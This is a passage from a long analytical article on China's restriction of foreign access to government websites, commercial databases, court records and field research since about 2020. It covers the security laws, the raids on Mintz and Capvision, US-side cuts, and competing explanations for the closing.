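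The way governments host their websites explains much of this pattern. Each province's general office sets up the infrastructure that provincial departments must use. Counties must use the systems of the province or city above them, but a prefecture-level city can get approval to run its own. One decision in a provincial capital can therefore block foreign access to dozens of sites at once, while the sites of a city with its own servers may stay accessible. This makes the blocking look more coordinated than it is, since fifty blocked sites in Anhui may reflect a single office's decision.

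The Supreme People's Court first blocked access to its website from abroad in November 2022. The American law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner described the block at the time in *Forbidden*. Lawyers who tried to open the site got a 403 error with the note "reason:GeoBL". The firm had reports of the block from the United States, Australia, Singapore and Mongolia, while users with Hong Kong addresses could still connect. China Judgments Online was also blocked. The court's English website stayed up, which made a technical fault unlikely, but it carried much less material.

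The court had just published draft rules on antitrust lawsuits and invited comments until 9 December. Its English site did not carry the draft, only a statement that the court would seek public opinions "at an appropriate time". A foreign company that relied on that site would not have known that the consultation was already open.

That block was brief, but the court restored it in September 2023 and has kept it in place since, according to Brussee. It now covers every address outside mainland China, including those in Hong Kong. When the block returned, however, Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner reported in a second post, also titled *Forbidden*, that foreigners could reach China Judgments Online again but had to register with a Chinese phone number to use it.

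Other bodies have tried geo-blocking and dropped it. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, blocked everyone outside the mainland, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan from 21 to 23 May 2024, then restored full access. The reason is not publicly known. Jiangxi province blocked foreigners from all of its provincial-level websites in early 2025 but had lifted the block by the time of Brussee's test in November, which shows that a block is easy to undo. Five of its prefecture-level cities still had theirs in place. The websites of Anhui, the court and the congress all displayed the same unusual error message, so they may have bought the service from the same supplier or from similar ones. Brussee thinks that officials are experimenting before they decide whether to block permanently, or using geo-blocks temporarily while they prepare a stronger restriction.

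Few websites give a reason for blocking foreign visitors. One local government site in Zhejiang redirects them to a page with the message that their address "was blocked due to a suspected attack". Brussee's team got this message even from connections that had never contacted the site before, so the administrators had evidently banned all foreign addresses and labelled every foreign visitor a suspected attacker. Attacks from abroad are a real problem for Chinese websites, and geo-blocking is a crude but effective defence against some of them. It also keeps out researchers, and it is impossible to tell from outside which group the officials meant to keep out.

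Most recently, *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) claimed in June that people in many places abroad could no longer open the websites of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, or of the central ministries of civil affairs, natural resources, and housing and urban-rural development. Researchers reportedly noticed when they looked for news of the school's new president. Li writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the Communist Party. She cites unnamed technical specialists for the finding that firewalls were deliberately blocking foreign visitors, and she gives no figures for the tests.

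The report is unconfirmed, but it would be important if true, because Brussee found that geo-blocking in late 2025 was concentrated at the provincial and prefectural levels, with the Supreme People's Court as the main national exception. Anyone with internet connections in mainland China and several other countries could check the four sites in an afternoon.

### Commercial databases

Foreign users lost access to several commercial databases in the same period. These were often more useful than the official websites because they gathered scattered records and made them searchable. The best known are CNKI, an academic database; Wind, China's leading provider of financial data; and the company registries Qichacha, Tianyancha and Aiqicha, where investors and journalists look up Chinese firms.

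Wind began to cut foreign access to its data in 2022, according to MERICS. CNKI suspended part of its service to foreign subscribers after a cybersecurity investigation, and the press reported the cuts in March 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which rarely explains its actions, openly gave cybersecurity reviews as the reason. Qichacha had closed to foreign users by 2023, and MERICS lists Tianyancha as closed too. Aiqicha's operator cites only "relevant laws and regulations" in a notice to visitors outside mainland China.

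Some platforms stopped licensing foreign customers. Others required real-name registration, in which users log in with a Chinese phone number tied to an identity document. Qichacha, for example, accepts only Chinese numbers. The real-name rule dates from 2012, but it made little difference to foreigners until the Cyberspace Administration tightened enforcement in 2021.

Phone checks and geo-blocks shut out different people. A Chinese student in Leiden who has kept her old phone number can pass the phone check, but she cannot open the Anhui government's website. A foreign scholar visiting Shanghai can read the Anhui site, but cannot log in to Qichacha without a Chinese number. Brussee thinks government bodies prefer geo-blocking partly because their websites have to serve every citizen, including those with no phone or few computer skills, and a geo-block doesn't inconvenience anyone in China.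 China Judgments Online is an exception, since it requires a phone number from Chinese readers too.

Some private platforms seem to have used geo-blocking, although Brussee says that the restrictions on them did not involve it. MERICS names Qichacha and Tianyancha in its discussion of geo-blocking, and Aiqicha displays a notice refusing access to visitors because of their location. A company under pressure from a regulator can easily combine geo-blocking with other restrictions.

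Social media have also become harder to join, which matters because the Supreme People's Court posts many of its announcements on WeChat and Weibo. When MERICS examined the main platforms, Weibo accepted new users with phone numbers from 36 countries. WeChat required two existing users to confirm a newcomer's identity, which is nearly impossible for someone who knows nobody on the service. Many apps are also missing from foreign app stores. Of 58 Chinese apps with more than 100 million monthly users, only 17 were in both Apple's and Google's stores in Germany. Some apps are missing for reasons other than secrecy. Google's ban in China gives developers little reason to use its store, and the video platform Bilibili left some regions over copyright.

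There is little evidence on whether the databases have reopened. Aiqicha's notice describes the restriction as temporary, but the notice was still up in November 2025. Neither MERICS nor Brussee reports that CNKI, Wind, Qichacha or Tianyancha has restored what it cut, though neither followed the services over time. Foreign users lost only part of CNKI, and some subscribers may have kept most of what they used.

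Getting around the blocks has also become harder. In 2022 Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner advised readers to use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere, and to choose a server in Hong Kong. By the next year the firm was recommending one on the mainland. Few established VPN companies offer mainland servers, because Beijing has driven out unlicensed providers to protect the original Great Firewall. Some services sell mainland connections to Chinese people abroad who want to watch films from home, but Brussee considers them less secure and less reliable. Large companies can instead ask a Chinese partner or subsidiary to look things up for them. MERICS warns that China's amended Anti-Espionage Law appears to be aimed at such workarounds, and the person in China who does the searching is the most exposed to it.

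## Legal risk and the loss of observers on the ground

Between 2021 and 2024 Beijing passed or revised four laws that make it riskier to gather information in China for a client abroad: the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Anti-Espionage Law and the State Secrets Law. Their wording is so broad that researchers often cannot tell in advance which facts they may pass on. This deters research on behalf of foreigners, though none of the laws bans it.

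Over the same years, many of the foreigners who lived and asked questions in China left the country. The Chinese government expelled some, the pandemic kept others away, and the US government ended several programmes that had sent Americans there.

### Checking one supplier

Suppose a German carmaker wants to buy batteries from a company in Anhui, the province whose government websites no longer open abroad. It hires a Shanghai due-diligence firm, which checks businesses for their prospective partners, to find out who owns the supplier, whether the supplier sells to the army, and whether it uses materials made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

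The firm can begin quite safely with company records. Chinese companies must disclose their shareholders, which some American states do not require, and the company register also lists subsidiaries and former owners. Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), in a chapter by investigators at the consultancy Secretariat, calls these records unusually comprehensive. Lawsuits are harder to check, because most judgments published since 2022 do not name the parties.

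The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, matters once the firm wants to send its findings to Germany. The law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), so a notebook counts. It restricts the export of "important data" and leaves ministries and regional governments to list what is important in their own fields. Stricter controls apply to "core" data, which includes anything related to "the lifelines of the national economy". The firm has to judge whether a battery maker's output falls into either class. If it exports important data improperly, it risks a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more and the loss of its business licence, and the employees responsible can also be fined.

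The same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If the carmaker also sells in the United States, it may want to use the report to show American customs officers that its batteries involve no forced labour. A customs service enforcing an import ban might well count as law enforcement, so the law could defeat the report's purpose. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases.

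Finding out who really owns the Anhui supplier is a different problem. Secretariat's investigators describe a man who appeared to be a large investor in a listed company. They found his name on a city's published list of rent subsidy recipients, which showed that he worked for a Shenzhen firm and was unlikely to have that kind of money. He was probably holding the shares for someone else. Anyone checking the supplier would want to look for its owner's name in similar public records.

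Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, a firm may use personal information that is already lawfully public "within a reasonable scope", unless the person clearly refuses. It needs the person's consent if the use has a major influence on their rights and interests, and exposing someone as a front for a hidden owner surely could. According to Creemers and Webster's (2021) translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a firm that sends personal information abroad must also tell the person concerned who the recipient is and get their separate consent. Few people under investigation would agree, and asking would warn them. Another article waives consent for information that is already public, but it is unclear from the text whether the waiver covers sending it abroad.

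The carmaker cannot solve this by having the work done in Germany, because the law also covers anyone abroad who is "analyzing or assessing" the activities of people in China. Much of the law resembles European privacy law, and it protects Chinese people against real abuses, but it covers the data of nominee shareholders as well as ordinary employees.

Next the firm telephones one of the supplier's former engineers to ask about military customers. The main risk is the Anti-Espionage Law, which was revised with effect from 1 July 2023. The old definition of espionage covered state secrets and intelligence. The new one adds "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", according to the National People's Congress' official English version, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). The clause applies to any foreign organisation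 or individual, with or without links to a spy agency. It covers only stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing the material, so downloading a published yearbook should be safe. A phone call to an engineer is harder to classify, because the law does not explain how spying out differs from asking questions.

State security officers can inspect a firm's computers and, in complex cases, question a suspect for up to 24 hours. Anyone they ask for evidence may not refuse to give it.

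Finally, the firm speaks to a local official, who mentions a factory inspection that his office has not published. The State Secrets Law already covered much more than defence. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) includes economic and social development, and science and technology, among its categories of secret. The revision that took effect on 1 May 2024 also tells agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if it leaked. The unpublished inspection could easily be a work secret. The legislature left the details to later rules. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, points out that it passed the revision after two readings, although most laws get three.

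Observers disagree about how much work secrets should worry foreign companies. Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the duty to protect them falls on government staff, that civil servants have had this duty since 2005, and that the United States has a similar category, controlled unclassified information. Secretariat's investigators read the term more broadly, to include unclassified information that agencies have shared with companies. The narrower reading seems closer to the text, but even under that reading, officials have good reason not to answer companies' questions.

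In April 2026 the State Council published Decree No. 834, which deals directly with supply chains. It covers the gathering of supply-chain information inside China, which according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* includes supplier due diligence, audits and questionnaires. The decree does not ban these activities, but refers back to the existing laws on data and national security. If an audit finds forced labour and the carmaker that commissioned it cancels the supplier's contract to comply with a foreign human rights law, the Chinese authorities may investigate the carmaker and restrict its trade or investment in China.

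The Ministry of Commerce issued procedures for these investigations in June. Mondaq's *China’s Mechanism For Industrial And Supply Chain Resilience And Security* reports that they cover foreign organisations that disrupt normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminate against them, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Chinese officials present the decree as a defence against foreign trade restrictions. People's Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* quotes a government researcher saying it "is not about decoupling". Whatever the motive, a buyer now takes a legal risk both by asking about forced labour and by acting on the answer.

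### Why vague rules deter more than they forbid

When a law is vague and the penalty includes prison, a sensible firm stops well short of wherever the limit might be. The law firm Linklaters points out in *China strengthens enforcement under the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) that the revised law contains no criteria or procedure for deciding what relates to national security and interests, so the authorities can decide case by case whether to investigate. In May 2026, a bipartisan commission that advises the US Congress made a similar complaint about China's national security laws in general, warning that enforcers have "immense discretion to determine what constitutes a violation" (quoted in Mint's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments, including offshore tech transfers*).

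Officials may also decide that a piece of information was sensitive only after someone has passed it on. Under the Anti-Espionage Law, the state secrets administration assesses the material once investigators suspect a crime. In one case that ended in a six-year sentence, a researcher at a state-owned enterprise, whom state television called Han, had sold his knowledge to foreign clients. Officials later found that he had passed on three state secrets, 13 pieces of "intelligence" and 18 commercial secrets. Documents containing state secrets have a classification level, but "intelligence" is not one of the levels, so a cautious person could not have looked for a stamp. (Han was not cautious. He had illegally downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's internal network.)

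Consulting firms' contracts often bar the experts they hire from revealing confidential information, but Linklaters warns that such a clause would not necessarily protect the firm from prosecution if an expert breaks it.

The risk also falls on people who gain little from taking it. A Chinese employee who makes phone calls for a consulting firm earns an ordinary salary and may go to prison, while the firm collects the fee and its foreign client gets the report. The people who answer those calls gain even less. When Kim interviewed officials and professors about open government in 2018, they had no strong reason to refuse. Since 2023, a professor asked for such an interview has had to consider whether somebody might later decide that his remarks concerned the national interest. The Anti-Espionage Law also requires citizens to report any espionage they discover, and the easiest way to comply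 with the law is to decline the interview.

Even weather data can be sensitive in China. In November 2023, state security officials announced a crackdown on illegal weather stations that were sending live readings abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Geotechnopolit argues that foreigners have exaggerated the significance of the series of security laws. Chinese legislators traditionally write in general terms and leave the detail to later regulations, and most of the changes to the State Secrets Law update it for new technology or make it clearer. Some favour openness, such as a requirement that officials classify information only where necessary and reasonable. These points are true and probably explain the drafting better than a plot against foreign business would. But researchers have to work under the general terms until those regulations are issued, and the author concedes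 that the investigations of consulting companies gave grounds for concern.

In June 2023 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin (NCSC 2023) that ambiguities in the Anti-Espionage Law created legal risks for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers. The warning was reasonable, but it also gives university lawyers another reason to cancel field trips.

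### What happened to Mintz, Bain and Capvision

The three best-known cases all began in the spring of 2023, before the revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect.

| Firm | What the authorities did | Ground they gave | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintz Group, due diligence, New York | Raided the Beijing office in March 2023 and detained five Chinese employees | Illegal business operations, then unapproved statistical work | Penalty of 10.69 million yuan; all five free by March 2025 |
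| Bain & Company, consulting, US | Questioned staff in Shanghai in April 2023 and took laptops and phones | None made public at the time | No detentions reported |
| Capvision, expert network, Shanghai and New York | Raided offices in several cities, announced in May 2023 | Failure to guard against espionage | Regulators accepted its reforms by October 2023; any fine is unknown |

Beijing's statistics bureau penalized Mintz for carrying out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022 (CNN, 2023). The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan of earnings and added a fine of the same size, about $1.5 million in all (Insurance Journal, 2023). Mintz had been doing the work for more than three years before anyone punished it. The penalty did not rest on any of the four new laws, so a firm that studied only those laws would have missed the rule that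 the bureau used.

The foreign ministry first said that Mintz was suspected of illegal business operations. The courts had removed most judgments for that offence from China Judgments Online, so a compliance officer trying to learn in 2023 what conduct led to a conviction could no longer read most of the cases.

According to Asia Financial, unnamed sources close to the firm offered another explanation, saying that Mintz had looked into suspected forced labour in Xinjiang. Nobody has confirmed that this prompted the raid. If it did, the statistical offence was probably a pretext.

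Wong (2025), in *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies*, reports that Mintz announced in March 2025 that its five detained employees had been released, but did not say when. They may have been held for up to two years. Foreign investment in China had fallen in 2024 to its lowest level in over three decades, and Premier Li Qiang was meeting foreign executives in Beijing the week of the announcement, so Wong reads the release as an attempt to reassure companies, which seems likely.

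The state published far more about Capvision, which connects clients with experts for paid interviews and had more than 300,000 of them on its books. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates a prime-time state television programme, which said that over a hundred foreign companies sent the firm more than $70 million between 2017 and 2020. When a client asked one expert, Han, about a product's cost and profit margin, he refused at first to answer, and a Capvision employee called to offer him double the fee. Another expert, who had worked for a defence company, told a client how many aircraft of a certain military model China had.

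Although the programme gave only the security services' side, most governments would object to a stranger paying for the second answer. The first question, about profit margins, is one that investors everywhere ask. The programme presented both as part of one campaign of foreign espionage, which gave viewers little help in telling ordinary commercial research from spying.

Capvision stayed in business. It set up a compliance committee within days of the broadcast. In October, according to Reuters' *Chinese government says consulting firm Capvision's 'rectification' complete* (2023), the firm said that regulators considered its reforms finished, and it promised to take the lead in defending the "bottom line of security" in its industry. Its foreign clients can presumably still buy interviews on topics such as shampoo sales, but they will find it much harder to buy one about semiconductors.

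Investigators have kept working too. Secretariat, a consultancy that sells investigations, concludes in a chapter published two years after the raids that access to information in China has improved considerably over the past decade or so, despite the recent laws. The firm has an interest in sounding confident, but its examples are specific, and they show that a patient person inside China can still learn a good deal about a private company's owners and government contracts.

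### The easing of 2024

Beijing has also loosened some of the rules. On 22 March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued new provisions on sending data abroad, which took effect immediately. They reduced the paperwork that the two data laws of 2021 had created, and foreign companies had lobbied for many of the changes.

The most useful change is that a company no longer has to apply for a security assessment on the suspicion that its data might be "important data". It may treat the data as ordinary unless the authorities have told it that the data is important or have published a notice that covers it. The provisions also exempt data from trade, manufacturing and academic cooperation, as long as it contains no personal information or important data. An ordinary company that sends abroad the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people in a year, none of it sensitive, needs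 no assessment, certification or standard contract.

These changes would help the firm checking the Anhui supplier. Its report may name a dozen people, far below the threshold. If nobody has classed battery output as important data, the firm can send those figures abroad too. But bank account details count as sensitive, so sending them still requires a standard contract or certification. The firm still has to inform people and obtain their separate consent where the law requires it.

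The provisions do not change the Anti-Espionage Law or the State Secrets Law, whose revision took effect less than six weeks later. They make it easier than it was in 2023 for a multinational to move payroll records to its headquarters, but they do almost nothing for a researcher who wants to interview an engineer about military customers. The easing is good evidence that Beijing does not want to stop all data from leaving the country, and shows that officials will narrow a vague rule when it interferes with commerce.

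### The people who left

Foreign correspondents were the most visible loss. In February 2020 China revoked the press cards of three Wall Street Journal reporters over the headline of an opinion article that none of them had written. On 2 March Washington cut the number of Chinese citizens who could work in the United States for five Chinese state media organisations from about 160 to 100. Two weeks later Beijing ordered out at least 13 American reporters for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post whose press cards were due to expire that year. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China counted at least 18 expulsions in the first half of 2020, more than in any year since the Tiananmen crackdown.

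The two governments agreed in November 2021 to ease visas for each other's journalists, and some reporters returned. Others still cover China from Taipei or Seoul. They can read the official documents that are accessible from abroad, but they cannot visit a factory or meet a source who is afraid to use the phone.

American students almost disappeared from mainland China during the pandemic. The Institute of International Education, which runs the standard survey, counted 11,639 in the academic year 2018–19, 211 in 2021–22 and 469 in 2022–23. Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador, put the number at about 800 in 2024. By comparison, about 277,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2023–24. China's border closure explains most of the collapse, but American students were slow to return after the borders reopened in January 2023. Xi Jinping invited 50,000 young Americans to visit over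 five years, but a short tour is not long enough to learn to read Chinese government documents. The loss will last longer than the pandemic did, because students who would have gone to China in 2020 would have been working as analysts in the 2030s.

Some visitors stay away because they fear they will not be allowed to leave. Under the Anti-Espionage Law, provincial security officials can stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving the country. The state security ministry can also stop Chinese citizens who are not suspected of espionage if it thinks they may harm national security once abroad. Courts and police impose exit bans under other laws too, often in commercial disputes. In July 2025 Wells Fargo, an American bank, suspended travel to China after the authorities prevented one of its bankers, a US citizen, from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal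 case. Such bans affect few travellers, but a company that hears of one may cancel trips for all its staff.

Chinese experts have also become harder to meet. The revised State Secrets Law restricts people's foreign travel for a set period after they leave posts with access to secrets. According to Mint, overseas investment rules that the State Council announced in June 2026 extend controls on transfers abroad to cover sending technical experts overseas or holding training there. Artificial intelligence researchers face separate travel limits.

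Contacts inside China face a greater risk. In February 2022 state security officers detained Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing. He had met foreign diplomats and journalists openly for years. In November 2024 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage. His family says the court treated the diplomats he had met as agents of a spy organisation. If lunch with an accredited diplomat can count as contact with a spy organisation, Chinese academics have good reason to turn down most invitations from foreigners.

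### What Washington cut

The United States also made decisions that reduced what Americans know about China. Some were part of a quarrel with Beijing. In July 2020 Washington closed China's consulate in Houston, which it accused of spying, and Beijing retaliated by closing the American consulate in Chengdu, which covered south-western China, including Tibet.

The US government also reduced contact through its own decisions. The Peace Corps, whose volunteers taught English in inland provinces, announced in January 2020 that it would leave China. In May President Trump signed a proclamation barring many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-related institutions, and in July he ended the Fulbright exchange programme with China and Hong Kong. Until November 2024 the State Department advised Americans to reconsider travel to China, and many universities will not pay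 for student trips under such a warning.

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding. Several cases failed, including the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scientists who had done nothing wrong could not be sure which past collaboration a prosecutor might question, and some stopped working with Chinese colleagues. China's Anti-Espionage Law deters people in much the same way, although American courts were far more willing to throw cases out.

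The US government has also cut back the collection and translation of Chinese material. For decades it translated foreign newspapers and broadcasts and sold the translations to libraries and scholars, but it closed that public service, World News Connection, at the end of 2013. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and to the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. Radio Free Asia, whose Chinese-speaking reporters had covered the Supreme People's Court's order to build an internal database, suspended its news operations at the end of October. The Department of Education cancelled its 2025 competitions for Fulbright-Hays grants, which had paid for language training and doctoral fieldwork abroad.

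These cuts have left fewer Americans in China to approach officials and fewer people in Washington who can read what those officials publish, but they do not explain why Chinese officials will no longer talk to foreigners. Congress could pay for fieldwork and translation again without Beijing's permission, but training people to do either takes years.

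## Why the closing happened

Chinese officials seldom explain why they withdraw a record or shut foreigners out of a website, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what disappeared, when, and who lost access. Four explanations are plausible. Beijing may be hiding records that foreign rivals have used against it. Its security agencies may have come to see any large public dataset as a leak. Leaders may want to keep bad news from their own people. Or the officials who run government websites may gain nothing from foreign readers and fear the trouble they bring.

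Each explanation predicts a different pattern of closures.

| Explanation | When records should close | Which records | Who should lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical rivalry | After foreign exposures and sanctions | Military suppliers, chips, science policy, Xinjiang | Foreigners, and Chinese readers only where officials cannot separate the two |
| Fear of data aggregation | After new security instructions, even without a scandal | Large collections, however dull each record is | Anyone who collects in bulk, especially from abroad |
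| Domestic politics | When the news is bad or an official falls | Unemployment, lawsuits against officials, personnel | The whole public, while officials keep their own copies |
| Bureaucratic incentives and weak networks | When inspections tighten, or at no particular time | No particular subject, but large differences between localities | Mostly people abroad, through neglect |

No single explanation fits every kind of record. Geopolitical rivalry explains the altered Xinjiang reports and, less certainly, the commercial databases. Domestic politics is a much better explanation for the court judgments and unemployment figures, and most of the websites that fail to load abroad seem to have been neglected. MERICS calls geopolitical tension a principal driver of the disappearing data, which seems right for technology policy but too strong for the courts.

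The most useful clue to why a record was closed is who lost access to it. Officials can shut out only foreigners with a geo-block or a phone check, as Anhui and Qichacha do. Deleting a record takes it from Chinese citizens too, which counts against the idea that the only aim was to keep it from foreigners. But this is good evidence only when foreigners had little use for the record, such as a judgment against a man who sold cigarettes without permission. Anyone in China who can read a page can also copy it and send it abroad, so an official who badly wants to keep a population table from American researchers may have to delete it for everybody.

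Beijing has given mostly narrow reasons for the closing. The Supreme People's Court cited privacy and bulk copying, the statistics bureau said it was improving its surveys, and the Cyberspace Administration cited security reviews for CNKI. Brussee notes that official instructions on open government also repeatedly direct agencies to clean up expired content. This accounts for some deletions.

Some of these reasons have merit. MERICS accepts that the youth unemployment rate had severe measurement problems. Privacy is a weaker excuse for the courts publishing fewer cases, because the rules that keep divorces and other private disputes offline date from 2016 or earlier, and courts went on posting more civil cases every year until 2020. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is a more plausible cause, since new uploads of civil cases fell by nearly 40 per cent in 2022, but it cannot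 explain why uploads of lawsuits against officials fell much further.

### Exposure, sanctions and concealment

Rivalry can set off a cycle that closes more and more records. A researcher abroad finds in a public record that a Chinese company or university supplies the army or the police in Xinjiang. A foreign government then restricts trade with it, perhaps by adding it to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The organisation, or an official above it, hides the records because publishing them now risks trade restrictions. Researchers turn to the records that are still public, and the cycle repeats.

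The best-documented case began in June 2022, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Silicon Twist*, a study of how the Chinese military buys chips for AI. Its researchers went through 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American firms such as Nvidia and Intel. They found no orders for Chinese-designed high-end AI chips.

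CSET also recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, whoever the buyer was. The Chinese military often buys from universities and private companies, so a ban on sales to named military buyers was unlikely to work. CSET urged Washington to collect more open-source information and warned against a full embargo, but left open whether the United States should try to manage the Chinese military's access to chips at all.

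In October 2022 Washington banned exports to China of the A100, then one of Nvidia's leading AI chips. The ban covered all sales of the chip to China, not just sales to military buyers. This is close to what CSET had proposed, but it doesn't show that the study caused the ban. The only visible link is a Nikkei Asia article about the chip rules that mentioned the finding, as CSET's *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD* records. American officials also had their own intelligence.

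In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said Beijing had cut foreign access to data at least partly because American think-tank reports had alarmed senior officials, according to Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*. The reports came from CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They included *Silicon Twist* and a CSET study of how Beijing recruits talent from around the world, which used the academic database CNKI.

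The Journal said the Cyberspace Administration had told data providers in March of that year to restrict foreign access to sensitive information such as patents and statistics. The University of California, Berkeley, library warned its users that Chinese authorities had flagged many kinds of content "previously viewed as mundane" for review. The library had heard that access would resume once publishers satisfied the regulator.

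Nobody has confirmed the Journal's account on the record. *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction* (Scharre, 2023) treats it as true and says that CNAS was disappointed. CSET was more careful, although a think tank gains some prestige from having alarmed Beijing. Its spokeswoman told Bloomberg that it had no insight into what might have triggered the restrictions. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese*, she confirmed that CSET had received notice in March of changes to its CNKI access and called the disruption "dismaying", but did not say what caused it.

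The think tanks probably hastened a closing that was already under way, and Schneider and Zhang (2023) read the Journal's report the same way in *China’s Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*. The Cyberspace Administration had tightened the phone-number rule in 2021, before CSET published *Silicon Twist*, and Wind had begun to cut off foreign users in 2022. Fieldwork had been getting harder since before the pandemic, according to an interviewee in The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

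The choice of which records to restrict is also odd. Restricting CNKI, which holds journal articles and dissertations, makes sense as a response to the study of talent recruitment, but it would not have stopped another *Silicon Twist*. If Beijing had mainly wanted to hide military purchases, it should have started with the army's own tenders. But *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, a period that fell mostly after the March restrictions. The PLA wanted bids from companies that had not worked with it before, and it could hardly reach them with secret tenders. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group in Washington, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from as late as January 2026.

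Foreign researchers who expect their sources to disappear have begun to withhold details about them. Probasco and colleagues left out references to the individual tenders they used because the documents were sensitive, so anyone who wants to check one has to write to them. The tenders are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues do not say why, and procurement sites may simply remove old notices.

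The loop has continued. In April 2026, when a US House committee was about to discuss bills to tighten the controls, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used PLA tenders from the previous three years to argue that American chips help the Chinese military. Buyers have adapted as well. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the data company WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 military tenders and found "procurement obfuscation" among buyers since the controls began. These buyers have at least as much reason to hide from American enforcers as from scholars.

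Beijing is sometimes openly hostile to foreign research. In December 2023 it imposed sanctions on Kharon, an American data firm, and on researchers including Nicole Morgret, a longtime specialist on Xinjiang (Areddy 2023, *China Imposes Sanctions on U.S. Data Firm*). The sanctions are stronger evidence of motive than anything the Journal's unnamed sources said about the databases.

Xinjiang also provides the clearest case of concealment. In 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment that warned of possible crimes against humanity there and drew extensively on Chinese government websites. Brussee reports that authorities then took down several of the source pages and later restored them without the sensitive passages. According to MERICS, the local governments of Hotan, Hami and Tacheng did this to reports containing population data after foreign researchers had used census figures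 as evidence of abuses.

The selective edits suggest that officials were hiding specific information, since someone clearing out old files would not restore a report with its population section removed. Chinese readers lost the figures too, but a local government had no other reliable way to keep them from foreigners. Still, nobody has published an order to make the changes, and neither MERICS nor Brussee dates the individual edits, so the link to the UN assessment in particular rests on the sequence of events.

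Until about 2022, Peter Irwin of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, used Chinese court data to count Uyghurs sentenced to prison. *Researchers grapple with the tightened data landscape in China* (Chen, 2024) reports that the local court stopped publishing such data amid the international outcry. But courts all over China were publishing fewer judgments by then, including in places that no foreign government was watching, so the outcry may not be why the local court stopped.

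Rivalry with the United States probably did not start the decline in disclosure on science policy, though it may well have deepened it. MERICS found that disclosure of documents on science and innovation started to fall after 2017, and it connects this with the start of the trade war. Brussee's later study puts the start of the decline in 2014, too early for the trade war to have caused it. The study also found less disclosure on personnel management, a subject of little use to foreign chip regulators. Rivalry is still the most likely reason why the latest five-year plan for science remains unpublished.

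This secrecy can also worsen the rivalry. CSET researchers argued in Time that without good data, analysts will tend to assume the worst about China, and the loudest voices will drown out careful ones. Scharre argued similarly in The Messenger's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), warning of miscalculation and even conflict. These writers have a stake in the issue because they lost sources they relied on, but their argument is sound. For example, a government that cannot find out which Chinese universities work for the army may restrict all of them.

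### Data aggregation as a leak

In 2018 the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which oversees China's secrecy system, posted an analysis on its website arguing that big data "blurs the boundaries between confidential and non-confidential data". According to Brussee, the analysis referred extensively to open-source intelligence by foreign spy agencies, armed forces and even Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public material. It cited a speech by Xi Jinping to link the problem to cybersecurity. Similar articles warned that even "garbage data" could be a risk.

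Officials have reason to worry that public documents can reveal a secret when combined. Secrecy officers normally review one document at a time, so they can miss a secret that no single document contains. *Silicon Twist* relied on 24 contracts out of 66,000 purchase records, and a clerk who posted one of them would have had no reason to think that it revealed a pattern. To judge the risk, the clerk would have to know everything else that was public and everything that might become public later. Nobody can know this, so officials who take the danger seriously can respond in two crude ways, by publishing less of everything or by limiting who can collect it.

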